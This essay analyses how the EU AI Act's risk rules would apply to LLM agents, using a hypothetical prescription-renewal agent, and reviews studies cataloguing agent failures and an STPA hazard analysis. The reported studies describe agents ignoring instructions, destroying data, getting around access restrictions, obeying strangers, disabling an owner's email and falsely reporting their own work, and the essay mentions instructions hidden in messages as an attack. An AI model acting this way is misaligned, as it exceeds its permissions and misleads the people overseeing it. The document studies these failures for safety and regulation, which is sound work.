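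Whether a regulator weighs benefits against risks could decide whether the prescription agent is legal. Suppose it causes two serious bleeds a year and prevents ten strokes among patients who would otherwise have run out of apixaban. A regulator who ignored the benefits might reject it. EU medical device law does weigh benefits against risks, and Article 9 lets makers combine its risk management process with the one they already follow under that law, so a regulator would probably count the prevented strokes. Makers of stand-alone systems have no such law to rely on.

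### Thresholds fixed beforehand

Makers must test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The wording suits language models, whose answers can vary by chance. For example, a maker could require the agent to detect a painkiller in at least 995 of 1,000 messages that mention one. The law requires the thresholds to suit the system's purpose, but it gives no numbers and, like the FDA's paper, doesn't explain how makers should derive them.

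*Article 15* also requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A maker might truthfully declare 97% agreement with doctors, but a clinic still wouldn't know how reliable the system is about ibuprofen.

Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. This wording covers emergent failures fairly well and isn't limited to foreseeable ones. In theory, a system that fails in a way nobody could have predicted might therefore comply with Article 9 and still breach Article 15. It is much less clear how a regulator would prove that the system could have been more resilient. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

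### How hard a maker has to look

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, used the phrase "known and foreseeable risks". Legislators added "reasonably" during the negotiations, presumably because almost any risk can be foreseen with enough time and imagination.

Teichmann takes "reasonably foreseeable" to mean what a reasonable provider should predict, given current knowledge of how people behave and where the system will be used. Courts ask a similar question in negligence cases, but a regulator can ask it before anyone is hurt.

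Under an economic version of this reading, a maker should keep searching as long as the expected benefit of the next search exceeds its cost. Suppose a round of tests costs €50,000 and has a 1% chance of revealing a failure that would otherwise cause €10 million of harm. The expected benefit is €100,000, so the maker should run the tests. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected benefit would be only €10,000 and the maker could stop. But nobody knows the probability of discovering a failure that nobody has thought of. The maker would have to guess it, and would save money by guessing low.

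The strict reading also has some support in the text. The Act covers "known" risks as well as foreseeable ones and doesn't specify who must know of them, so a failure described in a journal could count as known. Makers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Teichmann concludes that the risk a maker is allowed to leave in place shrinks as methods improve.

In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren applies similar reasoning to agents that interact with other companies' agents. She writes that makers can't test every possible partner, but that as these interactions become more common, their risks become harder to call unforeseeable. She proposes that makers test how an agent behaves under conflicting instructions, under competitive pressure and alongside systems with different goals.

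Counting every published failure is a problem because many concern one model in one unusual set-up. Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together, the two language models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The researchers were studying people who combine safe models for harmful purposes. The maker of an agent that renews prescriptions and writes no code would learn little from this result, yet on the strictest reading the result would be a known risk.

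A more sensible rule is that when a failure is published, the maker must check whether its own system could have it. The maker can run a test or explain in writing why the result doesn't carry over. In one MemEvoBench scenario, an agent repeats old advice to a patient who has since become pregnant. That failure is clearly relevant to any renewal agent with a memory, and a maker could test for it in an afternoon.

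Companies can now find relevant studies much more easily, because a language model can search thousands of papers for failures that might affect a particular product. A company that says it hadn't seen a study therefore has a weaker excuse than it would have had in 2021. Since Article 9 requires makers to document how they identify risks, an inspector can ask where they searched and why they stopped.

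### An unfinished standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18228, that could settle some of this by turning Article 9 into a working procedure. The public consultation on the draft ran until 30 July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

The next step is to deal with the comments, and there may be many. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that the draft had already received more than 400 requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to complete the AI standards in the last quarter of 2026. Even after they finish, makers get no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites the standard.

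The draft requires makers to consider how independently a system acts and how far its behaviour adapts during use when they look for characteristics that create risk. Nannini and colleagues conclude from Article 9 that an agent's maker must specify which actions run without a human, which need confirmation and what makes the agent escalate a case.

However, they don't expect prEN 18228 to include detailed rules for agents. They also find that the European standards as a group don't cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or agents that find new tools by themselves. The maker of a prescription agent that keeps notes on past cases could follow every standard and still have no agreed method for assessing that memory.

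Spain's data protection authority has adopted a blunter rule. Without human oversight, an agent shouldn't combine processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive data and taking actions that affect people. The prescription agent would do all three once physicians stopped reviewing orders in advance. The rule grew out of concern about attacks, such as instructions hidden in a message. It would miss many ordinary mistakes, but an inspector can apply it without a list of failure modes.

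### When the agent changes after its assessment

An assessment describes a system at one point in time. Under Article 3, a later change is a "substantial modification" if the maker didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The maker then needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues sort the changes an agent can undergo like this:

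| Change | Example | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected adaptation | The agent chooses among its listed tools or looks up a record | No, if the maker tested and documented it |
| Learning after sale | Data from the clinic changes the model's parameters | Possibly, if the assessment didn't cover it |
| Behavioural drift | Notes in memory gradually change which cases the agent escalates | Unclear |

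Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a new underlying model may count as a substantial modification, depending on whether the original assessment anticipated the update. Makers can therefore gain flexibility by describing future changes broadly in that assessment. A regulator should be wary of an assessment that permits "model updates" without naming the tests each new model must pass.

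Risk can change without a substantial modification to any single system. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it, following a plan declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate. But the maker of the alarm system tested it with the old scores, so the alarms may now miss patients who are getting worse. Each maker can say that it hasn't substantially modified its system.

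Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot be placed on the EU market. They argue that a maker has to be able to show that its agent still behaves as it did in the assessment. A maker that can't detect a change in behaviour can't show that oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring still meet the Act's requirements. In April 2026 they presented this conclusion as the current legal position, but the Omnibus has since postponed the requirements on which it rests to December 2027, or to August 2028 for medical devices.

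The reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on what counts as "untraceable". Suppose the prescription agent passed 8% of requests to a clinician when assessors tested it, but a year later passes on only 5% of 1,000 requests. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. The new patients may have simpler cases, or the notes in the agent's memory may have made it less cautious. To find out, the maker could run the original test cases twice, once with the agent's original memory and once with its current memory. If the agent passes on clearly fewer cases with its current memory, the notes are the cause.

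The maker can do this only if it has kept the old memory. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's memory, tool list and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and deciding in advance how much change triggers a new review. A maker that does all this can trace the agent's drift, so the argument no longer rules out its product. According to the paper, most current agents lack the monitoring this requires.

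They also point out that the number of possible action sequences grows too fast for exhaustive testing. With seven tools and eight steps there are 7⁸ sequences, or about 5.8 million. But many sequences can share one failure mode. If the pharmacy connection rejects every order that lacks a fresh result from the interaction checker, that one rule covers every sequence in which the agent skips the check.

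### Are agents too general for a product law?

In the University of Pavia policy brief *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) argues that better testing won't solve the problem. In his view, risk assessment under the Act needs a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity can be estimated. A sufficiently general agent has none of these. People value it because it does whatever they ask, and it can combine actions in ways its developers never considered. Its actions can also change the probability of harm. For example, if pharmacists see very few mistakes from the prescription agent, they may stop checking its orders carefully.

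The point about purpose is convincing for a general office assistant, because "helping users" is too vague to reveal any particular risk. Schnurr adds that such assistants usually have no original assessment to compare later behaviour against. If a nurse asks one to renew a prescription, it may be doing high-risk work that it wasn't sold for.

The diagnosis fits the prescription agent much less well. Faroldi himself accepts that regulators can assess agents in sufficiently restricted settings, and his examples include a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. One measure he proposes counts how often an agent is likely to break rules that its makers or regulators have set in advance. Suppose the prescription agent skips the interaction check in 1 of 2,000 renewals, uses an outdated dose in 1 of 1,000, and refuses a request without telling a clinician in 1 of 500. The expected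 number of violations per thousand renewals is then

0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5

This is useful because a maker can measure each rate without knowing why the agent broke the rule. But someone still has to think of the rules, and the total leaves out harmful actions that break none of them. Their harm belongs in *U*, which is the harm from failure modes missing from the list.

The criticism about misuse also assumes a stricter standard than the Act sets. Nobody can list every possible misuse of even a simple product such as a kitchen knife, and Article 9 covers only what is *reasonably* foreseeable. It also requires makers to keep reviewing the list and to learn from monitoring. On this reading, the Act requires diligence rather than a complete list, and a maker could comply even if a new failure appeared in the first month. Nannini and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they write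 that makers don't have to solve every problem with agents before sale, but must identify the problems, document what they have done about them and notice when those measures stop working.

A diligent search for risks isn't always enough, though, because the maker must also judge the overall remaining risk to be acceptable, allowing for failures that nobody has found. A maker can put a rough upper limit on the damage from an agent limited to a short list of drugs, with a dose check and a clinician who sees every refusal. The maker of an assistant with access to every file, mailbox and payment system in a hospital probably can't, however carefully it has searched. The Act could thus rule out some very general agents in high-risk settings, as Faroldi would expect, without requiring anybody to produce a complete list of failures.

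### What the supplier of the model has to tell

Much of what an agent's maker needs to know concerns a language model that another company trained. The FDA's proposed master files might keep that information between the supplier and the regulator. Article 53 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to the companies that build on them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the agent's maker must obtain this documentation and include the model's known limitations in its own risk management. The maker also remains responsible for foreseeable failures that the supplier didn't mention.

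The documentation may still be of limited help. A supplier can report that its model sometimes confuses units, but it can't know how the model will behave with one clinic's records and one pharmacy's order system. Nugteren suggests that suppliers should document what they know about how a model interacts with other systems and state plainly where they haven't tested this. The maker would then at least know which tests it has to run itself. Suppliers must also publish a summary of the training data, but the maker is unlikely to learn from it whether its test cases were in the data. Some developers of the largest models also publish risk reports, but these mostly cover severe dangers, not how well the model reads a medication list.

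For a high-risk system, Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the maker and its suppliers on the information and technical access the maker needs. The maker of the prescription agent could use this agreement to demand notice before the model changes. This doesn't work for tools that an agent finds while it is running, because the maker can't sign an agreement with a supplier it doesn't yet know about.

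Information becomes even more scattered after a system is sold. Article 72 requires makers to monitor their systems, including how those systems interact with other AI systems, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. An incident counts as serious only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. If the agent overlooks ibuprofen and the patient does not bleed, the maker does not have to report it, although the failure is the same as if the patient had bled.

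Suppliers of the most powerful models report real harm to the Commission's AI Office, while makers of high-risk systems generally report it to national authorities. Nugteren notes that each company reports only what it can see in its own logs, and that the Act has no mechanism for companies to share their monitoring results. The Omnibus helps when one company makes both the model and the system, because the AI Office will then usually supervise both. But if two makers build prescription agents on the same third-party model, and both agents misread the same abbreviation, each maker may treat the mistake as an isolated problem.

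## What studies of LLM agents found about how they fail

All of these rules depend on someone being able to list the ways an agent can fail. Researchers are now building such lists for LLM agents by reading traces and categorising the failures. Their results give a fair idea of how far a regulator can trust these lists.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to describe how systems fail when several agents share a task. It identifies 14 failure modes in three groups, based on more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build such systems. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the groups as problems of system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification of results.

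Suppose the clinic split its prescription agent into three, so that one reads the patient's message, another runs the interaction checker and a third sends the order. Configuring the second agent without access to the patient's record would be a design problem. If the first agent identified the ibuprofen but didn't pass it on, that would be a communication failure between agents. If the third sent the order without confirming that the checker had run, that would be a verification failure. Much of the list would also apply to the original single agent, because design and verification can fail there too.

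### A catalogue from 3,211 failed runs

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on programming tasks and on questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. In most tasks the agents first answered separately, then read one another's answers and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that had gone beyond one round.

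The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance, such as failures of reasoning, consensus and recovery. A language model then suggested more detailed labels from the traces, and the researchers removed overlaps, leaving 26. The most common label, in 62% of failed runs, was "persistent wrong framing after correction", where agents keep working from a mistaken idea of the question after a better one has come up. Premature consensus, where agents agree before anyone has checked the answer, was second at 60%.

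To test the list, three people read each of 200 failed traces and described the failures in their own words before seeing the labels. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fit a broad category and 93.4% fit a detailed label. Coverage was good, but about one error in 15 had no detailed label, even though the traces came from the same collection as the list.

When the annotators then used the list themselves, their choices overlapped by 0.82 on the broad categories and 0.73 on the detailed labels. This score is the number of labels two people share divided by the number that either of them uses, so two people who agree on three labels while one adds a fourth would score 0.75. Two careful inspectors could therefore count the failure modes in the same trace slightly differently.

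Pitre and colleagues also measured how many traces someone would have to read to find all 26 labels. They drew random samples of several sizes, ten of each, and averaged the results:

| Traces in the sample | Share of detailed labels found | Labels still missing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 2.1 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 0.2 |
| 3,211 | 100% | 0 |

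Samples of 50 traces included all six broad categories. This is not very surprising, because the researchers chose the categories themselves and even the rarest occurs in 14% of the traces.

The curve for the detailed labels, usually called a saturation curve, is more useful. Like the falling count of new triggering conditions in road tests, it shows when more testing of the same kind would probably add little. This would be the case if the last 1,000 traces of the prescription agent added almost nothing to the list. Producing the curve takes almost no extra work, because the maker only has to draw samples from traces it has already labelled.

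Its shape follows from simple probability. If a failure mode occurs in a share *p* of traces, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* traces is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A sample of 50 traces has a 92% chance of including a failure mode that occurs in one trace out of 20, but only a 5% chance of including one that occurs in one out of 1,000. Rare failures are therefore the last to be labelled, and they can still do a lot of harm. For instance, only 14 of the 3,211 runs contained a misread tool result, but a prescription agent that misreads a drug-interaction checker could cause a patient to bleed. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with someone instead of judging what they said, appeared in only one run.

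However, the curve can't reveal a failure that is absent from the whole collection. It has to reach 100% at 3,211 traces because the researchers took the 26 labels from those same traces. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the runs barely covered long tasks in which agents work through files, tools and memory. Running more debates would not have shown, for example, an agent repeating old advice to a patient who has since become pregnant.

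The method also loses some rare failures because the researchers told the language model not to keep "tiny one-off labels". Statisticians can use the number of failure modes that appear only once to estimate how much remains unseen, but that estimate holds only for more runs of the same kind. A regulator who receives a flat curve could ask the maker to add a few hundred traces from a different clinic and see whether the curve rises again.

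### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Failures of recovery appeared in 95% of the failed runs, but much of that is true by definition, since a team that discusses a question and still gets it wrong has failed to recover. The comparison with successful runs is more informative. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 runs that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The researchers used different instructions to label the two groups, so small differences mean little, but there was a large difference in persistent wrong framing, which occurred in 8% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones.

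A raw count of an agent's errors is therefore a poor measure of its safety. A count of the errors it hadn't corrected by the time it acted would be more useful. If the prescription agent first picks the old dose but corrects itself after opening the specialist's letter, the patient still gets the right tablets.

Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three, and they more often overrode a member who had been right at the start (in 18% of runs, compared with 11%). Access to relevant documents helped much more than adding agents, cutting the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. If this carries over to medicine, a clinic would gain more by giving its agent the patient's blood test results than by adding a second agent to check the first.

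### Failures without an error message

Ma and colleagues ran 12 existing agent systems, for tasks such as travel planning and stock research, at least 20 times each. In about 75% of the failures, the system gave no error signal and returned an answer that looked plausible but lacked necessary detail (48%) or contained a wrong fact (28%). Another 16% of failures were empty answers, which a very simple program can catch. Crashes and timeouts, which ordinary monitoring software detects, made up 8%.

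These are the silent failures that ISO, in its February draft, told medical device makers to include in the residual risk. The share is out of date, because the researchers used small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the models now on sale are far better. The problem may last longer, since developers can fix a crash much more easily than a wrong answer that looks right.

Finding these failures means reading the output, and developers with thousands of traces often give that job to another language model, called a judge. Ma and colleagues gave three judges the same final answers, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had failed but disagreed about how. In one run, the system replied that its tools could not answer the question. One judge classed this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact.

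A judge that reads only the record afterwards can also miss failures that are obvious while the system is running. In one example, a system repeats the right answer in an endless review loop and never delivers it. The judge may count this as a success because the right answer appears in the record.

Even a single judge is not fully consistent. Pitre and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna check 304 debates for premature consensus twice, using nearly identical definitions. The two sets of decisions agreed on 81% of debates, compared with about half expected by chance. Their method for building the catalogue did better. It reduced each trace to a short summary with evidence before assigning labels, and those labels matched the annotators' agreed labels with a score of 0.84 out of 1. Models that labelled whole traces directly were much less reliable.

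Suppose the clinic's supplier reports that misread records fell from 40 to 25 per 1,000 renewals after an update. If the supplier also switched to a new judge, that switch could account for the entire drop. The supplier should use the same judge before and after the update, and report how often its verdicts match people's.

Causes are even harder to identify. In some runs, Ma and colleagues saw one component find the right answer and another repeatedly reject it until time ran out. An engineer could blame the component that rejected the answer, or the designer who set no limit on rejections. Because the failure is emergent, a rule that demands a single root cause would force the maker to pick one arbitrarily. The maker can still show which change prevents the failure from recurring.

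### What users of coding agents reported

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies failures from everyday use instead of experiments. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as safety failures. The resulting catalogue of 33 types of risk also draws on 185 research papers.

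After training on 100 reports, two annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author on another 69. This suggests that people can learn to apply a detailed list consistently, although 69 reports are a small sample for 33 types.

In 40% of the incidents, the agent ignored an explicit instruction or limit. In about a quarter it destroyed data or code, and in 18% it got around access restrictions. Agents also gave false accounts of their own work. One developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then falsely reported that it had undone the change. Al Hasan and Biswas applied labels for false claims of completion, invented evidence and unjustified assurance 189 times, although one incident can carry several labels. Some of these labels have names like "deception", but they describe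 only what the agent wrote, not whether it intended to deceive.

Only two of the 185 research papers covered any of the three most frequent types of failure. Ten covered copyright violations, which came up in one incident. A maker who looked for known risks only in research papers would have missed most of what users complained about. An inspector should check that the maker also read users' reports on similar products.

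The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. Around two thirds of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up systems, but developers may use agents most for that work. The reports also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. One developer found out that an agent had set up a far too expensive database only when a $2,400 bill arrived six months later. If the mistake had cost $20 a month, the developer might never have noticed it and reported it on GitHub.

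This bias also affects the severity figures. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical, on a five-point scale based on damage and repair effort. People are more likely to report a deleted project than a badly named file, so the true share is probably lower. These ratings at least describe events that happened. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, instead rated 12 illustrative failures by judgement. They rated all 12 high or critical, so the ratings do little to help a maker decide what to fix first.

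### Agents with email, memory and strangers

The prescription agent will deal with people its maker never meets, and some of them may want something they shouldn't have. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents for two weeks, two using Claude Opus 4.6 and four using Kimi K2.5, with their own email accounts, chat, files and lasting memory. Each agent had an owner, but twenty researchers could write to the agents, and many tried to make something go wrong.

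The study describes 11 cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, started processes that never ended, and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret. It reported that it had deleted the secret, but the message containing it was still in the mailbox.

These cases show that the failures exist, which is all Shapira and colleagues set out to do. They don't show how often such failures would occur in a clinic, where agents should have far narrower permissions. The researchers also describe attempts that the agents resisted, but don't treat these as proof of safety. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. A maker who reports that "testers could not make the agent do this" should therefore say how many testers tried and for how long.

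Two agents running on the same model got the same request, from someone who wasn't their owner, to move a file. One refused and the other complied. They later discussed the request and agreed on a more cautious policy. The model alone evidently didn't determine the outcome. The difference may be due to chance or to the agents' separate memories and earlier conversations. A regulator therefore can't assume that agents at two clinics will behave the same way just because both clinics bought the same product.

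In another case, two agents correctly rejected a suspicious message and took each other's agreement as confirmation. But both had relied on the same weak check, so their agreement added very little assurance, as with any two safeguards that can fail for the same reason.

### Failures that recur

Several kinds of failure turn up in more than one study, although the tasks and methods differ widely:

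| Failure | Where it appeared | Possible form in the prescription agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success when the task isn't done | Al Hasan and Biswas; Shapira and colleagues | It tells a patient that her order has gone through, but the pharmacy's system rejected it |
| The agent goes beyond what it is allowed to do | Al Hasan and Biswas; Shapira and colleagues | It renews a drug that the clinic has taken off the list |
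| The system already has the right information but doesn't use it | Pitre and colleagues; Ma and colleagues | The checker returns a warning and the agent sends the order anyway |
| Nobody properly checks the result | Cemri and colleagues; Pitre and colleagues | The agent settles on the old dose without opening the specialist's letter |
| The work never ends | Ma and colleagues; Al Hasan and Biswas; Shapira and colleagues | It keeps asking the patient the same question and never passes her to a clinician |

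The maker of any new agent should assume that these five failures apply until its own tests suggest otherwise. But the agreement between the studies is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because their lists are not fully independent. For example, Ma and colleagues took their three groups from Cemri's team, and researchers more easily recognise a failure that already has a name.

Other failures depend heavily on the task. In the study by Pitre and colleagues, calculation errors occurred in 26% of failed runs on financial questions but 3% of other failed runs. An agent that gave no answer to a medical question still had none in the next round 89% of the time, compared with 25% for financial questions. The prescription agent's maker therefore could not reliably use a catalogue of failures from finance to estimate how often patients would be left waiting.

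How an agent fails also depends on the model. According to Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly failed by giving incomplete answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often gave no answer, and GPT-4o-mini tended to state wrong facts confidently. In a clinic, a model that gives no answer could leave a patient without apixaban, while one that states wrong facts could send the wrong dose. If a supplier switched from one to the other, the patients harmed and the type of harm could change even if the overall failure rate did not.

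### When the model changes

A catalogue of failures takes months to build, and by then the supplier may have moved to a new model that fails differently. Al Hasan and Biswas found a possible example. Reports of agents losing track of earlier instructions or of the state of a project peaked at 22 in September 2025, then fell every month to 5 in January 2026, while reports of failures as a whole showed no such steady decline. They suspect the drop is due to newer models, which can take in more text at once, but can't confirm it because users don't consistently record which version they used.

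Other failures come from the software around the model, and a better model may not remove them. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 incidents more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that makers should record where each failure arose, because this helps predict which catalogued failures will remain after an update.

Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish failures that better engineering can fix from those that may require a different design. The agent that disabled the email program had no tool for deleting a single message, and a developer could add one. But a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell a clinic's rule from a sentence in a patient's message. A new model built the same way would probably share that weakness, even if it made the mistake less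 often.

The broad categories will therefore probably still apply to a new model, and the detailed labels remain a good list of things to test, but the frequencies have to be measured again. A stronger model may also fail in new ways, because it can take on longer tasks and reach situations where the old model would have stopped.

A maker can check whether its catalogue still fits a new model by repeating the exercise that Pitre and colleagues used. People who haven't seen the catalogue describe the new model's failures in their own words, and the maker counts how many have no label in it. If 7 of 100 failures had no label with the old model and 20 of 100 have none with the new one, the catalogue is out of date, even if the new model fails half as often.

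## A hazard analysis of one agent system, worked through

Catalogues of agent failures are compiled from traces of past failures. A maker can also find many failures before its agent handles any requests, by starting from the harm and working backwards. One widely used method for doing this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers apply to systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars. Its basic text is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

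### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander's software had to switch off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

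An FMEA, which goes through a system part by part, would probably have missed this, because no part had failed. Leveson and Thomas explain that such methods assume a part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets FMEA aside for a similar reason in its analysis of coding agents inside an AI company.

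According to the handbook, STPA found every scenario that older methods found in comparisons, and many more. That claim deserves some caution because Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, but the reasoning fits the clinic's prescription agent well. A parts list would include the language model, the patient's record, the interaction checker and the link to the pharmacy, and all four can work normally while a patient gets a drug that her specialist has stopped.

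### What the clinic wants to prevent

The analysis starts with losses, meaning outcomes that patients, the clinic or anyone else involved would find unacceptable. The next step is to list hazards, which STPA defines as states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This is closer to what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation than to what it calls a hazard. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.

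| Loss | Hazard in the STPA sense | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A drug injures a patient | She has a drug or dose that is wrong for her now | Patients receive only drugs and doses that are right for them now |
| A patient falls ill for lack of a drug | She runs out of a drug she still needs | Patients don't run out of drugs they need |
| Private health information leaks | Someone without permission can see her record | Only people with permission see it |

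"The model misreads a date" is a cause, so it doesn't belong in the middle column. Analysts who start with causes tend to stop at the ones they already know. Leveson and Thomas recommend at most seven to ten hazards at this stage.

### Who controls what

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. For the clinic it would look roughly like this, from top to bottom:

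| Controller | Commands | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who set the rules | Choose the drugs and the conditions for renewal | Samples of traces, complaints |
| Clinicians | Start, change or stop a drug; decide cases the agent passes on | The agent's summary, the record, the patient |
| Agent | Send an order, question the patient, pass on a case | The patient's message, the record, dispensing history, the checker |
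| Pharmacist | Hand over the tablets or query the order | The order, the pharmacy's own records |

The patient is at the bottom of the diagram, and she decides whether to take the tablets. A command is something a controller can send, and the analysis doesn't assume that anyone obeys it.

Drawing the structure already reveals two gaps. A specialist at another hospital can stop a drug but cannot notify the agent directly, so the change reaches the agent only through the clinic's record. The dispensing history shows whether the patient collected her tablets, but the agent receives no information about a bleed unless she writes again or someone adds it to her record.

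Pharmacists in the Utah trial can see which renewals come from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. This extra safeguard is useful, but a physician who finds a mistake has to tell whoever sets the agent's rules, or the same mistake will reach the next pharmacist.

### Four ways to send an unsafe order

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. STPA distinguishes four types, and the analysts go through all of them for every command. For "send order to pharmacy", they might write:

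| Type | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent sends no order for apixaban when the patient still needs it and has two days of tablets left |
| Given | The agent sends an order for a drug that a specialist has stopped |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends the order before the interaction checker has returned its result |
| Stopped too soon or lasts too long | The order allows 90 days of tablets although the patient needs a blood test within 30 |

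The fourth type, in the last row, applies only to commands that have a duration, and sending an order takes an instant. But the permission the order creates lasts much longer. In Utah the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Analysts can treat that permission as the command, as in the table, or they can mark the fourth type "not applicable" and add a separate command, "cancel order", which someone could send too late. They find the same problem either way, but an analyst who only writes "not applicable" would miss it, and might not notice that the agent has no way to cancel an order.

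Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". That is plausible, since a command is either given or not, and a given command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof covers only the types, not the facts about a patient that make an order unsafe, and no proof guarantees that the analysts will think of all of those.

STPA also requires analysts to assume the worst case. A pharmacist may well catch the order for the stopped drug, but the analysts have to keep it on the list because safeguards can fail.

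### Tracing one order to its causes

The agent might order a drug that a specialist has stopped because the specialist wrote a letter but nobody at the clinic updated the medication list, so the agent never learned of the change. It might also have opened the letter and overlooked the sentence about stopping the drug, or a note in its memory might still describe the patient as stable on apixaban. The analysts should also look at what happens after the agent's decision. Even if the agent correctly sends no order, the pharmacy could refill the prescription automatically, which no improvement to the language model would prevent.

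People can also be causes. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, which applies STPA to software that helps doctors diagnose patients, includes over-reliance among the factors to consider. In the clinic, a doctor might approve the agent's order without opening the letter.

Another cause long predates AI agents. At UW Health in Wisconsin, doctors who stopped a drug used to record this at the clinic but didn't have to tell the pharmacy, according to *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a 2003 study in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the drugs doctors had meant to stop. CancelRx, which UW Health introduced in October 2017, sends the pharmacy an electronic cancellation. It works for prescriptions the clinic sent electronically, and doctors can still opt out.

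If the cancellation never reaches the pharmacy, the patient can collect another box. The label on the box and the pharmacy's dispensing history then both show a current prescription. Because both come from the pharmacy, an agent that compares them gains almost no evidence that the prescription is still current. The Utah system checks a photographed label against a national database. A regulator could ask whether that database would show a cancellation that the pharmacy never received.

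### From a cause to a test

"The agent must not renew stopped drugs" is a correct constraint, but it gives a tester little to work with. A better one would be:

*The order system rejects a renewal unless the clinic's record lists the same drug and dose as active at the moment of sending, and no letter about the patient is waiting for someone to process it.*

A tester could create 200 fictional patients whose drug has been stopped in one of the ways above, and require the system to block every order. The tester should also create 200 patients who still need their drug, and count how many the rule wrongly holds up. Those cases should go to a clinician the same day. The rule does not cover automatic refills, so the clinic and the pharmacy need a separate constraint for them.

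The order system should enforce the rule because the agent could overlook an instruction, just as it overlooked the letter. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose the same kind of enforcement for agents in general. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting because its user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. This happens even though the calendar and the email tool both work properly.

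Doshi and colleagues turn the results of an STPA into four kinds of rule on tool calls. For the prescription agent, a program could block any order for a stopped drug, require a completed interaction check before each order, allow a mild steroid cream without further questions, and ask a clinician to confirm an order when a letter is waiting.

The researchers also built a mathematical model of the calendar agent and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, and found none once the rules were added. This is much stronger evidence than a test on examples, but it applies only to the mathematical model and depends on correct labels. If nobody has marked the appointment as private, or the drug as stopped, the rule will not apply. They had not yet built the software to enforce such rules in a real agent.

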